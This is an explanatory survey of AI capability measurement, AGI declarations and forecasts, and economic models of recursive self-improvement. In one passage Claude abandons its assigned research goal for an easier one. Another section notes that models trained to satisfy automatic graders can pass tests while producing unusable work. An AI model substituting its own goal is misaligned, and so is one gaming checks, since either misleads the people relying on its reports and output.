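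METR found that the length of task AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a person, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In February 2026 it estimated this length, called the 50% horizon, at about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, which made the estimate mostly a guess. Measuring the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released with this method requires longer tasks, and paying people to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

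A long horizon also doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for that long. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and usually an automatic score, and the people it times are often new to the code. Someone who has worked on a program for years might finish the same task much faster.

In August 2025, METR tested how much automatic scoring matters by giving 18 tasks from real open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed some of the passing code and found that none of it was ready for a project to accept. It often lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or was hard to maintain. The model was old even then, so the 38% figure is a poor guide to current systems, but passing tests still doesn't show that software is usable.

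### Paid work

The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment because it uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project took the freelancers 11.5 hours. The AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

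In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, completing about one project in six acceptably. A client who doesn't know in advance which one will succeed has to check all six and have the other five redone, and the checking reduces the saving. Still, the best score had risen more than sixfold in about nine months.

AI systems have scored much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human work on 70.9% of tasks. The Remote Labor Index had appeared only weeks earlier with a best score of 2.5%. The type of work is probably the main reason for the gap. GDPval's tasks mostly call for a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and they come with the background information the worker needs. A freelance project may require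 a working game or a set of consistent architectural drawings, and one broken file can make the whole delivery useless.

### Robots in homes

Robots that do physical work also have to operate in unfamiliar surroundings. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that robots using its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, although they sometimes failed. Later that year the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. Owners could have a 1X employee control NEO remotely for chores it had not learned.

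If a person can control a robot remotely, a tidy kitchen doesn't show whether the robot or the person did the work. A demonstration is evidence of machine ability only if it comes with figures for how often the chore succeeded and how often a person took over. Success in one home is also weak evidence, because the coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

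In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A verifiable task has a result that a fixed rule can check, such as a Lean proof. In an open-ended task, the system must also choose the goal, the method and the standard of success. The record fits their description. A model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that the best system failed five out of six freelance projects.

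Training offers a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a proof checker can grade millions of attempts with little computing power and no mistakes. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody can grade wedding plans on that scale, because feedback on a wedding comes only once, months after the first decisions, and guests may disagree about it.

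One reading is that the gap is a lasting difference in kind. If AI becomes excellent only where a rule can check its work, then advances in mathematics are weak evidence of progress in management, politics or art, where no such rule exists. Building an automatic grader for such work may not help much, because a model trained to satisfy the grader learns what the grader measures, which can differ from good work. For example, code can pass every test and still be something nobody wants to maintain.

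The other reading is that training will eventually close the gap in open-ended work. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That prediction covers only work that can be tested, but many open-ended jobs contain such work. A wedding planner, for example, has to keep to a budget, seat every guest and avoid booking two events in one room.

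The boundary also moves within a single project. People chose the problem in each of the famous mathematical results, which supports the first reading. But in the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude gave up on its assigned goal, found a related one it could reach, and judged the result worth writing up. Choosing a new goal is an open-ended task, even if a computer could check the resulting proof.

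The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence for a lag, because human reviewers rather than a fixed rule decide whether the work is acceptable. But each project starts from a client's brief, so the index doesn't test whether a machine can decide what is worth making. AI systems also still fail most of the projects, and the early gains may have come from the easiest ones.

People are evidence that the gap need not be permanent. They learn to run businesses and plan weddings from sparse, late and contradictory feedback, so at least one kind of physical system can learn this way. Current models may need far more feedback than people do. If so, better graders would narrow the gap slowly, and more efficient learning would narrow it faster. Present evidence makes a lag more likely than a permanent barrier, but it doesn't show that the lag will be short. A clearer test would give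 systems months of work with no brief and no automatic score, and have people who did not build them judge the results.

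## Expert declarations, surveys and forecasts

Experts who know how AI systems have performed on tests and in practical work still disagree about whether AGI exists. Some think it has already arrived, and others do not expect it for decades. They often mean different things by the term, so an expert's date for AGI is of little use without their definition.

### The argument in Nature

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in the journal Nature that language models already have human-level general intelligence. They use a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They concede that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers,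 but think people can recognise clear cases, such as human beings, without one.

Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by the evidence that people use to judge each other. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding. We go by what the colleague says and which problems he or she can solve, and the evidence adds up without any single decisive test. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence:

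1. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They hold that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that the third is a higher standard than we apply to people, since very few people ever make such a breakthrough. AI systems have since produced proofs that bring the third level closer, at least in mathematics.

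Most of their replies to objections argue that if a person could lack some feature and still be intelligent, a machine can lack it too. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took one. Models rarely act without a prompt, but the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers every question correctly, would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

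Several philosophers found these replies too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias to require a human ability such as controlling a body. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may include the ability to form new goals in new situations, which the oracle lacks. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related objection that the argument conflates "general intelligence" with "AGI". The oracle might be intelligent without being able to do nearly everything a person can.

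Tim Maudlin rejected judging intelligence by answers alone. An enormous look-up table could in principle hold a good answer to every possible question, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that good answers are better evidence of intelligence when they come from a person than from a machine. His point about inference is fair, but a table can only hold answers that somebody has already put there, and models have solved problems that nobody had solved before. Maudlin's argument, like Searle's, leaves open how much a machine can do.

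### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

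Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", but he did not define the term. The AGI Society pointed out that neither he nor Brockman named a test that Astra had passed to qualify as AGI.

Huang had already declared AGI achieved on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, but by a different standard: the ability to create a billion-dollar company. R&D World reports that a briefly viral app would have met this standard for him, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Nvidia has also defined AGI as top-tier scores on professional exams. A machine could pass those exams without being able to start a company, so it is unclear what Huang was claiming in September.

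Gary Marcus, the critic behind the ten-task bet, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester makes a similar charge against Marcus, who helped develop the definition based on ten mental abilities and then judged Astra by the much harder tasks in his bet.

Marcus had already answered the Nature article at greater length. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good scores on known tests do not establish this competence. They add that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they reason abstractly.

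Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same rating, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. This matters more than the pigeons do, because overconfidence leads to mistakes that someone can observe and count. They also dismissed AI's mathematics as the recombination of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems. That is now harder to defend, because AI has since solved the famous Navier–Stokes problem.

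### Worse than most people at some things

Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also answers no, for a simpler reason. Writing in early 2026, before Astra, he listed tasks at which the best systems were still worse than almost all humans:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding their way around simple websites, or piloting a drone
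- running a vending machine when a customer is trying to cheat them
- learning from experience over periods longer than about a week
- knowing how confident to be in their own statements.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed, especially in the use of ordinary software, but long projects are still a weakness.

Todd could agree with Chen and colleagues' Nature paper on every item in this list and still disagree with it about AGI. Chen and colleagues compare a machine with an individual person, and because nobody is good at everything, they accept gaps in the machine's abilities. Todd compares it with skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks, because employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random. A machine that outdoes most mathematicians but cannot organise a bathroom renovation can meet Chen and colleagues' standard but fails Todd's.

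The stricter standard is better for predicting economic effects. Todd prefers it because a machine with large gaps remains a tool that makes people more productive, while a machine without them could replace workers outright and do research by itself. The looser standard may be enough for judging whether humans are still the only things with broad intelligence, and current systems come much closer to meeting it.

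### What surveys of researchers found

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts conducted the largest survey on the subject, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that respondents gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, 738 researchers had put the 50% point in 2060.

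AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation fully, and the 50% point was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could outperform people at every task could also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Many researchers evidently did not have a worked-out view of the future, and the wording of the question shaped their answers.

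The 2047 figure depends partly on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then merges the curves, and both steps involve judgement. For example, if three people put the 50% point at 2030, 2045 and 2150, the median is 2045 but the mean is 2075.

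The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers about method rather than dates. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI within five years if they also expected a new idea to emerge, so the figure is not a forecast that AGI is far away, though critics of AI often quote it as one. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on software that gives models tools and memory, and some respondents may have considered these part of current approaches.

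In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute worded the question much more carefully. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry, alongside superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. For LEAP, an AGI is a system on sale that meets two conditions:

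- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

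News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the condition that it happens at all. An 80% chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. This is a rough figure because it combines the medians of two separate questions. The standard is also high enough that a system that did every office job as well as an average employee would not meet it.

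LEAP's method has caused misunderstandings before. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of that scenario and later corrected. The two are very different, because a respondent could answer 23% while being sure that most of the panel would not choose the fastest scenario.

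### What experts say about an intelligence explosion

Fewer surveys cover whether AI research could become self-accelerating. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 25 experts. All but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk. This shows that informed people take the idea seriously, but not how likely they think it is, since someone who puts the chance at 5% can also agree that it "could" happen. The same applies to "may" in the headline of Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), which attributes to experts the view that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

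In a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute described hypothetical results from tests of AI's research ability and asked how much progress would speed up if those results came in. This kind of question is more useful because it shows whether forecasters disagree about what the results would imply or only about when they will arrive.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means of pacing such development. The petition does not show what employees who did not sign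 believe, but the signatories see the work from inside and were asking for a way to slow down their own employers.

Unease extends beyond the companies. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might hold this policy preference because superintelligence seems close, or because present systems already look dangerous enough.

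### Current forecasts and how they will be settled

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has detailed criteria for deciding when the AGI described in its main question on the subject has been achieved. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, score highly on sets of exam and programming questions, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions when given a robot body. A system that could do all the world's office work would therefore not qualify if it couldn't control a robot well enough to assemble the car.

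According to Longterm Wiki, the median Metaculus forecast in 2020 put AGI about 50 years away. By early 2025, users gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates but that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ends its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction wrong. Benaich is otherwise strict about scoring. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, and he counted only two of his ten predictions for the past year as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

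The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. The first is an Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
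| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| Eli Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| Metaculus users, early 2025 | One system passes four tests, including the model car | 2031 |
| LEAP superforecasters, May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

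The dates in the table are for different events, so the gap of more than twenty years between the top and bottom overstates the disagreement. For example, an Automated Coder might be unable to do most other jobs.

The three members of the AI Futures Project are also much less certain than their dates suggest. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gives a 10% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070. All three forecasters assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a law or an agreed slowdown would push the dates back.

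Their simplest method extrapolates *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. His overall forecast is somewhat earlier because it relies on a fuller model.

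The starting point is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimate their own speed-up at about 4, while METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which it suspects is too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, only a year later. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months, even Kokotajlo's starting point would give early 2030. Nobody has watched this trend long enough to know whether it will continue.

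Judgement enters these forecasts in other ways. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why Kokotajlo moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. He had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and new measurements supported this. He had also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the faster pace, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. News reports can lag behind such revisions. Voss's October headline about Kokotajlo pushing AGI back to 2034 referred to a change he had made in January, before he shortened his forecasts twice.

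### How earlier forecasts turned out

For most of the field's history, forecasters expected human-level AI too soon. Over the past two years, the usual mistake has been to underestimate progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from 2024 and 2025, including his own, with what happened.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
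| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
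| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, was among the most accurate. Its writers now estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace it described. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

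AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges the leaders much more harshly. Of five prominent predictions that had come due by September 2026, it counts one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The Ledger counts a prediction as a miss even if the event happens a few months after the deadline, whereas Todd considers how far off the date was. Five predictions is also a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. Some misses are large by any method, such as that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

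Forecasters in the table were too slow mainly on test scores and company revenue. They were about right on the wider economy, which has so far changed little, so the table does not show that AGI must also come sooner than they think. A forecaster who expected machines to master mathematics in 2054 and office work in 2050 has been badly wrong about mathematics, but may not be equally wrong about office work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record on AGI itself, since it can arrive only once. Still, a group that was 28 years out on one milestone has little reason to trust its dates for the others.

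### Who answers and who gains

People who believe that AI will achieve little are less likely to spend a career on it, so surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists. AI Impacts checked whether some kinds of researcher were more willing to answer and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but that check cannot correct for who entered the field. Researchers are also experts in building AI rather than forecasting it. Superforecasters have forecasting skill but lack that technical expertise, and recently their predictions about AI have been less accurate than the researchers'.

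Company leaders who make claims about AGI have money at stake. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site "the birthplace of AGI". On the same day, Pachocki published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. Pachocki's employer would also gain if people believed its models were powerful, but a call to slow down could hurt its business, which makes it an unlikely form of advertising.

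Leaders can be right despite a financial interest, and they see unreleased models that outside forecasters do not, which may be one reason their forecasts have done fairly well. This access is a reason to give weight to a leader's prediction about something measurable in the next year, but it gives much less support to a declaration like Huang's, which contains nothing anyone could check.

Market prices offer a forecast from people with a different incentive, since investors lose money if they are wrong. Roytburg (2026) interviewed the economist Basil Halperin for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Halperin thinks the best place to look is the real interest rate, the return on safe bonds after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to the real rate. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real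 rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but are still far below 10%, and Astra's release hardly moved them. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that long-term yields on US government bonds have tended to fall around major model releases, which suggests that investors had expected more. But investors may be making the same mistake as the superforecasters.

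## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Some economists and AI researchers have written equations for how AI might improve itself and tried to estimate the values in them. The equations show which quantities determine whether progress speeds up or levels off, but most of those quantities are poorly known. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that years of advances could happen in months or less, though it calls the evidence preliminary.

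### Good's argument as an equation

Good argued that a more intelligent machine would be better at designing machines. The simplest equation for this is

dI/dt = k · Iᵖ.

Here *I* is the machine's skill at AI research, which starts at 1, and dI/dt is how fast *I* is rising. The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *p* determines how much each improvement helps with the next. If *I* doubles, progress becomes 41% faster when *p* is 0.5, twice as fast when *p* is 1, and slightly more than twice as fast when *p* is 1.1.

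That slight difference has a huge effect. With *k* at 0.5 a year, *I* grows as follows:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 23 | 1,808 | about 1 million |
| 19 | 33 | about 13,000 | about 10 trillion |
| 20 | 36 | about 22,000 | infinite |

When *p* is 0.5, the machine keeps improving, but its growth rate falls from 50% a year to about 8%. When *p* is 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When *p* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and *I* reaches infinity after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. That is 10 years if *p* is 1.2, 20 years if it is 1.1 and 200 years if it is 1.01. A small error in *p* can therefore move the date by centuries or mean that *I* never reaches infinity.

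### Why real growth stops short of infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real machine to reach infinity. An exponential curve can describe an animal population's growth well until overcrowding stops it. Similarly, the equation with *p* above 1 might fit AI over a very large range of ability and then fail.

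Ord also points out that the equation assumes improvements feed back instantly. In practice, designing, training and testing each new system takes time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements are.

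Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in 1985 where the generation time does shrink to zero. Suppose AI systems do the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If a doubling could never take less than a month, speed would stay finite, but computers would eventually become about 4,000 times faster each year, which people living through it could hardly tell apart from a mathematical singularity.

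The more useful question is whether AI progress could keep speeding up for a while without adding human researchers or chips. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration.

### Returns to research

The value of *p* depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

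With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls. Most industries fit this pattern. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort.

AI could break the pattern because better software can increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let *A* be the efficiency of its software. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives A^λ × A^(1−β), and the exponent becomes

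p = 1 + λ − β.

This is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is roughly how many times technology doubles when research effort doubles. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the returns are 1.25 and *p* is 1.1, as in the last column of the table. If β is 0.6 instead, the returns are 0.83, *p* is 0.9 and progress slows down.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI could already do all AI research and estimated the returns for software. They argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. But a return above 1 does not determine how far the acceleration would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore also included the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research and the distance between today's software and the best software possible.

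### Estimates for software

Counting AI researchers in this way treats enough weak ones as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

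An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to be divided among them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the draws. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

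The 49% chance assumes that the model is right, but the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Tadepalli also derives his capability figure from METR's time horizons. That figure may be too high, because much of AI research is more open-ended than METR's tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a less explosive result with a different calculation. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

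1. The returns to research. They take software efficiency and research effort each to have tripled every year, which gives returns of 1.
2. The rise in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Nobody has measured this well.
3. The rise in capability when software becomes more efficient. Their figure is 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

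The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff estimate for themselves. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

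The gap between 9% and 15% is only weak evidence that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency is improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below 9%. But companies now use far more AI in their own research, so effort may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is increasing. They conclude that acceleration has probably not become self-sustaining but could do so soon.

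### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

A million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas about AI, which often means training a model. If chips for experiments are scarce, adding researchers may only make each of them wait longer to use the chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research uses chips and labour with equal weight, and labour increases a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. In general, labour can make up for missing chips if the elasticity is above 1, but the number of chips limits how far output can rise if it is below 1.

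*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between chips and employees from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies respond to cheaper chips by using many more of them per employee, the two are good substitutes.

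Using raw computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to full size needs far more computing power than it used to. When they counted these experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

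If the elasticity is below 1, software can cause an explosion only if ideas become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research, and they describe the evidence on those returns as mixed.

Their data are not enough to determine which version is right. They have 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and they assume that research always uses a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. The result could change if the true ratio varied over time, though not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

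People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers need fewer chips because they choose experiments more carefully and learn from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. However, a one-time gain like this does not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as it improved. It might, but nobody has shown that it will.

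A stronger reply is that the limit on output may be very high. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output could only double because chips and labour had equal weight. If chips had a weight of 1%, the limit would be a hundredfold increase. A bottleneck would then rule out endless acceleration but allow progress far faster than today's.

Chips might also limit the training of new models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements in algorithms mainly helped the largest training runs. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, better ideas will be of little use without larger computers. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed number of chips, because their companies were buying more every year. AI researchers without new chips would have a reason to look for such methods.

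### Feedback through the wider economy

The models so far assume a fixed number of chips, but better AI can help design chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of fields in which research in one field helps the others. It adds a second loop in which higher output pays for more research.

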